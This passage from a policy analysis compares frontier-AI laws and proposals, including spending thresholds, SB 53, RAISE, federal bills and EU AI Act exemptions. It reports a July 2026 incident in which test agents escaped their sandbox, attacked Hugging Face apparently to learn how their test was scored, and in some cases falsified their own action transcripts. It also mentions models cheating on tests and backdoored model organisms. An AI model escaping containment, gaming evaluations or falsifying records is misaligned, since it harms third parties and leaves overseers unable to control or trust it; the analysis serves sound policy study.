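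They also argue, drawing on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, that economies gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people try it out in many ways. They worry that if every use might need an assessment, senior managers will take control of decisions about using the technology and employees will experiment less. This is plausible, but HB 1709 never took effect, so there is no record of what it would have done. A narrower definition of "decision" would also remove much of the assessment burden.

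For dangerous research, the more important objection is that rules about use apply too late. If a model learns during training to deceive, a bank that later uses it to assess loans can neither detect the problem nor fix it. Legislators would also have to predict which uses of the technology will be dangerous before anyone can list what those uses are.

These objections are fair against a law aimed at banks and employers, but weaker against a rule about how a developer uses its own models. Letting a model write training code or run experiments without review is also a use, and the developer is the only party that can see the risk and act on it. A few uses inside the laboratory are much easier to list than all the uses in the economy. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves include "high-stakes internal deployments" among the things a covered company should disclose.

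### Subsidiaries and small firms

A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending just under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this problem. Banking rules take common control into account, labour law can treat linked businesses as a single employer, and courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner. They add that a crude attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. The June draft of SB 1047 contained a similar safeguard, under which courts would disregard a corporate structure that developers had set up to limit their liability unreasonably.

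This reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for looser arrangements. A large developer could fund a start-up, supply it with computing power and buy the results without legally controlling it. A statute could cover this by counting research that a company pays others to do, but it would have to state this explicitly.

The harder objection is that small firms may do dangerous work. If the ability to help design a biological weapon spreads to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss most of the developers who can build such a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the most advanced companies would still pose special risks and need special rules. That may be true, but it doesn't address the small firms, for which they admit that "we do not have any very good answer".

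They suggest that a second company-based rule with a different threshold might cover smaller firms doing the dangerous work, if there were only a manageable number of them. If there were many, governments might restrict who could possess or use powerful models, but this would seriously curtail personal liberty, and the results would be doubtful unless other countries joined in. They are most confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

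Their best example against SB 1047 strengthens this objection. They use o1-mini to show that a cheap model can match expensive ones. A company-based rule would have covered it, but only because OpenAI, a rich company, happened to build it. Within four months DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published its own reasoning model. If small models can be as capable as large ones, sooner or later small companies can make them. A spending threshold therefore works best if dangerous abilities appear first at a few rich companies and spread slowly. Whether they spread slowly is probably the most important factual question in the dispute, and a legislature has to guess the answer when it sets the threshold.

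### What counts towards the $1 billion

The $1 billion figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text includes only spending on "covered artificial intelligence research and development". This means activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at about the level of a typical person or above. The rule therefore still depends on defining a kind of work, although it was meant to avoid defining dangerous work.

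For a conglomerate such as Alphabet, which trains the Gemini models and also owns a search engine, an advertising business and a driverless-car company, only spending on covered research counts. The salaries of the people who train Gemini clearly qualify, but the cost of training a driving model probably doesn't, because driving isn't a wide range of intellectual tasks. The cost of a data centre that both answers search queries and trains Gemini would have to be split, as would the cost of designing a chip that does both, but the sample text gives no method for doing this.

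The method would hardly matter for Alphabet, which would almost certainly be far above $1 billion on any sensible reading. But it could decide whether the law covered a carmaker or retailer that spent $1.3 billion on speech recognition, product recommendations and one general-purpose model. If the company's accountants assigned $400 million to the first two, it would be outside the law.

This boundary problem is much milder than the one OpenAI and Anthropic faced when they sorted risky projects from harmless ones. The company makes the classification once a year, an auditor can check it against the accounts, and a mistake changes the result only near the threshold. Because of the word "foreseeable", a company couldn't avoid coverage just by giving its research a modest official purpose. The text counts planned spending as well as past spending, so it would cover a well-funded newcomer before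 its first big training run.

The difficulty returns when legislators assign duties. If the parent company is the covered developer, it would be absurd to make it report on its advertising business, so the statute has to specify which activities the duties concern, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's own list of disclosures does. If the law covers only the subsidiary that trains the models, it may miss a security department elsewhere in the group that guards the weights. Adding up the whole group's spending settles whether the group is covered, but a drafter still has to decide which duties each company in it has.

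### The comparison with banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main American precedent is finance, where many rules depend on the size of the institution. They contrast it with medicines, where the rules attach to each drug. Developing a drug takes years, and the process changes little from one year to the next. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer usually can't do anything to make it more dangerous. A bank, however, goes on providing its products, so a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

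AI resembles banking when a developer runs the model on its own computers, because an intruder or a careless update could affect every customer at once. The resemblance is weaker when the developer publishes the weights. A downloaded copy is more like the pill, and supervising the company afterwards does little to make that copy safer.

Economists have debated the same choice in financial regulation. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) defines an activity-based rule as one that restricts an activity on its own, and an entity-based rule as one that restricts a combination of activities within a firm. Borrowing money for short periods and lending it for long ones are both ordinary business, but a bank that does both can collapse if its depositors all want their money back, and its collapse can bring down others. On this account, the case for regulating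 the firm is strongest when the danger comes from the combination. That supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of the agent and the biology model. It gives less support to regulating a company because of a single hazardous experiment, which would be just as hazardous if a university did it.

The case of MetLife, a large American insurer, shows how difficult it can be to single out a company for regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress allowed a council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, to place a firm that was not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's distress could threaten the financial system. The Council did this to MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision. She found, among other things, that the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into distress, as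 its own guidance required, and had wrongly refused to consider what the extra regulation would cost. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

Policy then changed with the administration. In 2019 the Council said it would look first at risky activities across the market and single out individual firms only if that approach failed. In 2023 it dropped that order of preference.

An agency that had to name dangerous AI developers one at a time could expect similar lawsuits, and would find it even harder to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. A fixed spending threshold in the statute avoids this, because the agency only has to show that the company spent that much. But Congress then has to choose the right number and update it.

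### What federal proposals attach to

There have been several federal attempts to choose that number. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). They later split it up, and its safety rules for the most powerful models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On the same day in July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June, and ARI has published its own.

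| Proposal | What brings a developer in | Reach inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Enforcement starts at external release, as Kwon and Casper interpret it |
| Great American AI Act draft | A frontier developer's revenue, above $500 million a year | Audits twice a year, whether or not there is a release |
| FRONTIER Act | A model above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for big spenders | Yearly audits of large developers, but reports on each model at deployment |
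| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that cost over $100 million to train and earned its operator $500 million in a year | Excludes incidents during structured testing |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The "most capable" models and "large" developers, both undefined | Testing before public release, plus periodic reviews of internal deployments |
| ARI's blueprint | A model of at least 10²⁶ operations, and $100 million spent on training in a year | Treats internal use as deployment |

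The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, praised it for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, the bill adds up spending across affiliated companies over the previous 36 months, which addresses the simplest form of evasion, splitting spending between affiliates. The threshold for a "large" developer is $1 billion, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a similar figure for one year's spending, but the bill counts three years, so a developer spending an average of about $333 million a year would meet the threshold.

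The bill keeps the compute threshold that advocates of regulating the company wanted to replace. A company could spend $5 billion on AI and have no duties under the bill if no single model passed 10²⁶ operations. To count as a large developer, a company must also have had more than $50 million in revenue. That condition spares small businesses, but a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale would also avoid the heavier duties, whatever it was training. Revenue is a poor measure of the danger from research, because research comes before sales. ARI's trigger avoids this problem by counting only what a developer spends on training.

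The AI Kill Switch Act shows that a bill can fail to cover the event that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers systems offered to outsiders, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

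The main proposal in OpenAI's blueprint is a compulsory government evaluation before public release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the evaluators could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The blueprint goes further on internal work. OpenAI concedes that evaluations tied to release may not give governments enough information, so it also proposes periodic outside reviews of internal deployments, security, monitoring and progress towards AI that improves itself. These reviews would apply to developers above "specified capability thresholds", but the blueprint doesn't say what the thresholds are. Khan thinks their level will decide whether the rules protect start-ups or make it harder for them to compete with companies like OpenAI.

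ARI's blueprint goes furthest. It would require developers to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, and to report any major change within four business days. The reports would use quantities an auditor can measure, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of results that a person examined. Developers would still have to classify this work into four broad categories, but nobody would have to decide which experiments were dangerous before the reporting duty applied. In an emergency, the government could halt development or internal use for 72 hours, and would then have to ask a court for an extension.

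None of these proposals is law. On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Bills that Congress has not passed by the time its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

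Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have stopped states from placing certain kinds of new duties on AI developers. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Under the revised version, a state could keep covering developers or research that the federal thresholds miss.

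## State laws for large AI developers and the Hugging Face breach

Three states have passed laws for frontier AI developers. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. All three require developers to report certain accidents to the state. However, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, it was doubtful that any of these laws required OpenAI to report the breach.

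### A model trigger and a company trigger

SB 53 applies to a company because of the models it trains, and the company's revenue determines how much it has to do. The law's text, which the AGORA database of AI laws includes as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. RAISE works in much the same way, as Kwon and Casper describe it.

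SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 but has no condition about the cost of training. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which settles one of the counting questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. It doesn't mention the computing power that another model uses to generate practice data.

The duties in SB 53 attach to different things:

| Duty | Who has it | What it attaches to |
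|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | Release |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | The company's handling of its frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Internal use |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Every frontier developer | An event involving a frontier model, released or not |
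| Refrain from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers | Every frontier developer | The company as an employer |

At release, a smaller developer has to report little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

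A large developer's safety framework must explain how it assesses and limits these risks. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must follow the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". That is slightly too harsh, because a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but a company with a weak framework can comply easily. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

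The whistleblower rules have a wider scope than the rest of the Act. A frontier developer's employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents can warn the attorney general about a catastrophic risk from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including one trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The developer has no duty to report an incident involving that smaller model.

### Who is covered

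Outsiders often can't tell which companies SB 53 covers. As of 26 January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Google's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold for a large developer, so it must have been missing from the list because nobody outside the company could show how much computing power it had used to train its models.

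California has no register of covered developers, so each company in effect works out for itself whether the law applies. New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. This is an improvement, but the register identifies only the companies, not the models they run internally. New York's RAISE Act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

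Which companies a law covers depends heavily on its trigger, as three invented examples show. The first is a technology giant that spends $3 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Its engineers are so efficient that its best model took only 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and none of its other models took more. The second is a start-up with 30 staff and $2 million in revenue. It used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model on biological data, and the model can help someone make a virus more dangerous. The third is a supermarket group with $60 billion in revenue. Its small AI division spends $300 million a year and has trained one general-purpose model, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of $130 million.

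| Company | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | $1 billion research-spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant with an efficient model | Not covered, because no model passes 10²⁶ operations | Not covered, for the same reason | Covered |
| Start-up with a dangerous model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Supermarket group with a small AI division | Covered, with the duties of a large developer | Covered, because the model passes both the compute and cost thresholds | Not covered |

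The giant would become a large frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it began one training run above the threshold. But its framework and incident reports would have to cover only its frontier models. The company could leave out the efficient model, even if that was its most capable model.

The supermarket group's grocery sales make it a "large frontier developer". This is defensible because revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, and the duties concern the group's AI model, not its shops. It is odd, however, that an independent start-up training an identical model would have only the lighter duties, although its model would be just as dangerous.

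None of the three triggers covers the small firm with the dangerous biology model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check. However, it can only recommend that the legislature change them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

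### What "use it extensively internally" decides

SB 53 and RAISE address internal use more explicitly than most AI laws. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models in-house, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks, although SB 53 lets it propose another reasonable schedule.

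The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Neither state defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how closely it is connected to other systems, or how far the company relies on its work.

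The phrase determines whether the company has to review the risk before staff start using the model. If the planned use is extensive, the framework should provide for a review as part of the decision to begin. If it isn't, staff could start without one, and the state might first hear about the risk in a summary months later.

A company might have 3,000 employees using one model to summarise meetings, while five researchers let another write training code and launch experiments. The first use is more extensive by headcount or hours, but the second is far more dangerous. OpenAI described its use of the long-horizon model that escaped its sandbox as limited, so it could have argued that this use was not extensive. Anthropic would find that argument much harder to make about Mythos, which its staff used widely.

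Although the meaning of "extensively" is unclear, a company's regular summaries must still cover internal use of any extent. A company can define the word in its own framework, but the state can then hold it to that definition, so a cautious company has a reason to define it narrowly or not at all.

It is also unclear whether testing counts as "use". The definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a company could argue that a hacking test is part of development and that the duties about internal use do not apply to it.

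### Assessments that go out of date

This uncertainty about scope is one of three gaps that Kwon and Casper find in US and EU rules on frontier AI. Another is that the rules require models to be assessed at fixed points, although a model used in-house can change every day. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily throughout February while giving it new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company may have had nothing to disclose, because each change was small and the company decides which changes are large enough to count. The company may also have made several variants for different jobs, which then develop separately.

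The remaining gap is regulators' lack of information. A regulator usually establishes jurisdiction over a company before demanding information from it. With internal models, the regulator may need the information to establish jurisdiction, because only the company knows how much computing power it used or what the model does. Regulators in California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently check them. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans before testing begins.

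Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of trigger that could replace a vague word like "extensively". A functional trigger depends on what the system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A mechanical trigger depends on a quantity, such as the total computing power the company has used to run the model. Functional triggers are more closely tied to the danger, but the regulator has to trust the company's description. Mechanical triggers are easier to verify and harder to game, but they may have little to do with risk.

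A rough calculation shows how poorly a mechanical trigger might fit a hacking test. Suppose 1,200 agents, about the number involved in the July breach, each write 50 tokens a second for two days (172,800 seconds), using a model with a trillion weights. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the total is:

1,200 × 50 × 172,800 × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10²²

That is about one five-thousandth of 10²⁶ operations. Agents also read text, but even if reading took ten times as much computing power as writing, the total would still be tiny compared with a large training run. A limit low enough to cover this test would also cover much ordinary programming. A functional trigger based on reduced safeguards would have covered the July test immediately, because OpenAI had switched off its usual filters on hacking.

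A low compute limit could be combined with functional criteria. The limit would require a company to tell the regulator that it was using a model, and the criteria would determine whether heavier duties applied. The regulator would still depend on the company's description to apply the criteria, but it would at least know which model to ask about.

### The breach of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently without anyone telling them to.

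LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, of which 700 took part in the attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Soon afterwards, Arnold and Llerena explained the attack as an attempt to get the answers to the test. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them, in a way it hadn't expected.

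The attack compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and imposed costs on the company, which had nothing to do with the test. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. They call the attack the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public. A law whose duties began at release would have done little to regulate the internal model.

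### Why OpenAI arguably didn't have to report it

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident". Its definition of the term has four categories, and RAISE and SB 315 use the same definition. RAISE, New York's law, had not yet taken effect in July, so it could at most cover a similar breach in future.

The first category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, if this causes death or bodily injury. It doesn't apply here because the attack was on Hugging Face's systems and injured nobody.

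The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The breach was an autonomous cyberattack, one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists, but it came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

The third category is loss of control of a frontier model, and the statute again requires death or bodily injury. The breach therefore falls outside this category too, even though "loss of control" in its ordinary sense describes what happened very well.

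The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It applies only when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July it was hard to say whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had broken through its restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide this. They may simply have used every available means to complete the task. LawAI later reported that some agents had successfully falsified the transcripts of their own actions, which makes it much easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI.

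The condition about evaluations is probably met as well. The breach happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking in a contained environment, not to test whether the agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accept that better hacking makes an agent's actions potentially more serious, but say the same is true of most improvements in AI. They think this breach, with its limited cost, fell far short of the mass injury or destruction that the statute describes. It seems reasonable to reply that hundreds of agents working together on an unrequested attack made a billion-dollar attack look more likely than before. But nobody has a good way to measure the increase, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it was "material".

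The internal model may not have been a "frontier model". According to LawAI, public data doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it was below that threshold, its deception would not count under the fourth category, however dangerous it was. Deception by the Sol agents could still count if Sol was above the threshold.

Arnold and Llerena's strongest criticism is that a company often needs a full investigation to know whether these conditions are met, even though reporting is meant to start one. They conclude only that there was "arguably" no duty to report, and the evidence about falsified transcripts has weakened their case somewhat since July. But if the duty is this unclear after such a conspicuous accident, the law is unlikely to produce many reports of less conspicuous ones.

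California might not have learned much from a mandatory report. The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, demand a technical investigation. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed more than this in public statements, and it also informed the EU's AI regulator.

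### Attaching the duty to the developer

In response to an order from Newsom, LawAI proposed amendments to SB 53. The most important amendment for scope would attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. Any frontier developer would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training. Nobody would then need to establish whether OpenAI's internal model had passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. LawAI expects that as training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold will soon be more capable than today's best.

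This is the kind of hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan described. It would cover every model at OpenAI, but not the efficient giant or the biology start-up in the table above. It fixes the problem of a dangerous small model at a company that also has a large one, a problem the July breach may have exposed.

LawAI would also replace the four categories with events that observers can recognise. These include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack by a model. Each would be reportable whether or not anyone was harmed. Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look for them. The Office of Emergency Services could add new categories by regulation, compel records and testimony, and examine the systems involved.

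The category for circumventing controls could be very broad. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and some cheating involves getting round a restriction. If every such event in training required a separate report, a large developer might have to file thousands, and officials could miss the serious ones. LawAI's proposal needs a way to group minor events, perhaps in the quarterly risk reports it also recommends. An autonomous attack on another company's computers is a much clearer category, and would have covered the Hugging Face breach by itself.

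### The case for narrow duties

There are good reasons for SB 53 to require so little. Reporting takes up people's time, especially that of the engineers trying to contain an incident. Kwon and Casper also worry that unclear or badly written rules about internal use could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. A company that tries a model on a new task every day can't treat each task as a separate product launch.

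Developers also have trade secrets to protect. If a detailed report leaked or was released through a public-records request, competitors could learn how a company trains or tests its models. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact the documents they publish, and exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from California's public-records law. But this protection also prevents the state from warning other developers about a weakness they may share. LawAI proposes letting the state give such warnings confidentially.

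Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems, as they could under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for assessments, so that companies could not easily avoid reporting by skipping them. They would also let companies combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports. For urgent incidents, a company could send a simple notice first and the details after it had dealt with the problem.

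Politics also shaped SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, was more demanding and never became law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's supporters included Anthropic, but several industry groups opposed it or wanted changes. To address their concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. Without that last change, California might well have had a clear right to a report on the Hugging Face breach.

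These arguments mostly support short, confidential reports with sensible deadlines. They give much less reason to limit reports to incidents where someone has already been hurt. Arnold and Llerena argue that a light reporting duty can cover many more events than a heavy one, because an unnecessary report imposes little burden.

### What followed from Newsom's order

On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. He wanted the definition of critical safety incidents widened to include what Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) calls "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". He also asked how the state could require emergency shutdown mechanisms,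 some of which had been in the bill he vetoed.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider incident reporting and shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. State-licensed auditors would test models, and the state might assign auditors to companies rather than let companies choose their own.

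The recommendations would extend the law much further into research. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that independent testing would apply throughout training, development and deployment. The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model can design its successor without human input. Such a cap would regulate an activity, which SB 53 almost never does, and officials would have to decide which research counts as self-improvement. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, much as they would under ARI's blueprint.

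The proposed shutdown power would apply to an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and withdraw the order once the danger passed.

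None of this is binding without legislation. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He was willing to call a special session if legislative leaders agreed, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), but otherwise expected the next administration to finish the work in five or six months. California is also suing OpenAI over the breach.

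Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that at the start of December Newsom was planning another executive order, to help agencies put new AI rules into effect quickly once they pass. An order can prepare officials for a new law, but only legislators can change the definition of a critical safety incident, and they don't return to Sacramento until 7 December. Until they change it, a developer whose agents broke into another company could make the same argument that was available to OpenAI in July.

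## The EU AI Act and its research exemptions

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to one regulator, the AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Whether the Act required this report depends on what counts as a "serious incident" and on when a model comes under the Act. The second question is harder because legislators designed the Act around products that reach a market and exempted much research.

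### How a product law came to cover models

The Commission based its 2021 proposal on EU product safety law, which places duties on whoever first supplies a product for sale or use. The proposal concerned AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had no particular purpose, so legislators added a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. LawAI explains that they also had to distinguish models from the systems that use them. They did not revise the whole text to match, and the definition of a serious incident still mentions only systems.

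The heaviest of the added duties fall on companies with the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out in detail how a company can comply.

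### When a model or system comes under the Act

A model usually comes under the Act when its maker places it on the market, which Article 3(9) defines as first making the model or system available on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. This covers a free chatbot but, on an ordinary reading, not a model that nobody outside the company can use.

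A company can also put a system into service, which Article 3(11) defines as supplying it for first use by a customer or "for own use in the Union". A bank that builds software to assess loans would qualify even if it never sold it. But only systems can be put into service under the Act. Article 2(1)(a), which sets out the Act's scope, mentions general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. This difference matters because the duties about systemic risk apply to models.

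The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. An American developer might therefore be covered if its engineers in Paris used an in-house coding agent, or if the Paris office used research the agent produced in California. If the agent and everything it produced stayed in California, none of these provisions would obviously apply.

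Recital 97, a numbered paragraph in the Act's preamble that courts use to interpret its articles, connects the rules for systems with those for models. Under the recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". However, the duties for models should not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

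The Act exempts two kinds of research. One exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It lasts while scientists are using the model, but it doesn't cover ordinary tools that they happen to use. Under Recital 25, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before its maker places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption includes commercial development, but not work done by a model or testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that it could cover every stage from planning to post-training, or only some of them.

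### Four systems at one developer

Suppose a developer with offices in California and Paris has four AI systems, none of which outsiders can use.

| System | Provision that matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A model built only to study deception | Article 2(6) | Exempt, even while researchers use it |
| A model in training and meant for sale | Article 2(8) | The work is exempt for now, but the Code expects risk assessment during development |
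| A model under test and never meant for sale | Article 2(8) | Exempt, perhaps permanently |
| An unreleased model that writes the company's code | "Own use" and Recital 97 | Disputed |

The deception model is what safety researchers call a model organism, a model deliberately given a fault so that they can study it. In one experiment that Pistillo cites, researchers trained models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and then tested whether safety training removed it. Nobody would sell such a model, but researchers often start from a general-purpose model that its maker did not build solely for science. Because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, Pistillo thinks the exemption might still apply if only the finished system was built for science. Article 2(6) doesn't mention containment, so a deceptive model with internet access could be as exempt as one on an isolated computer.

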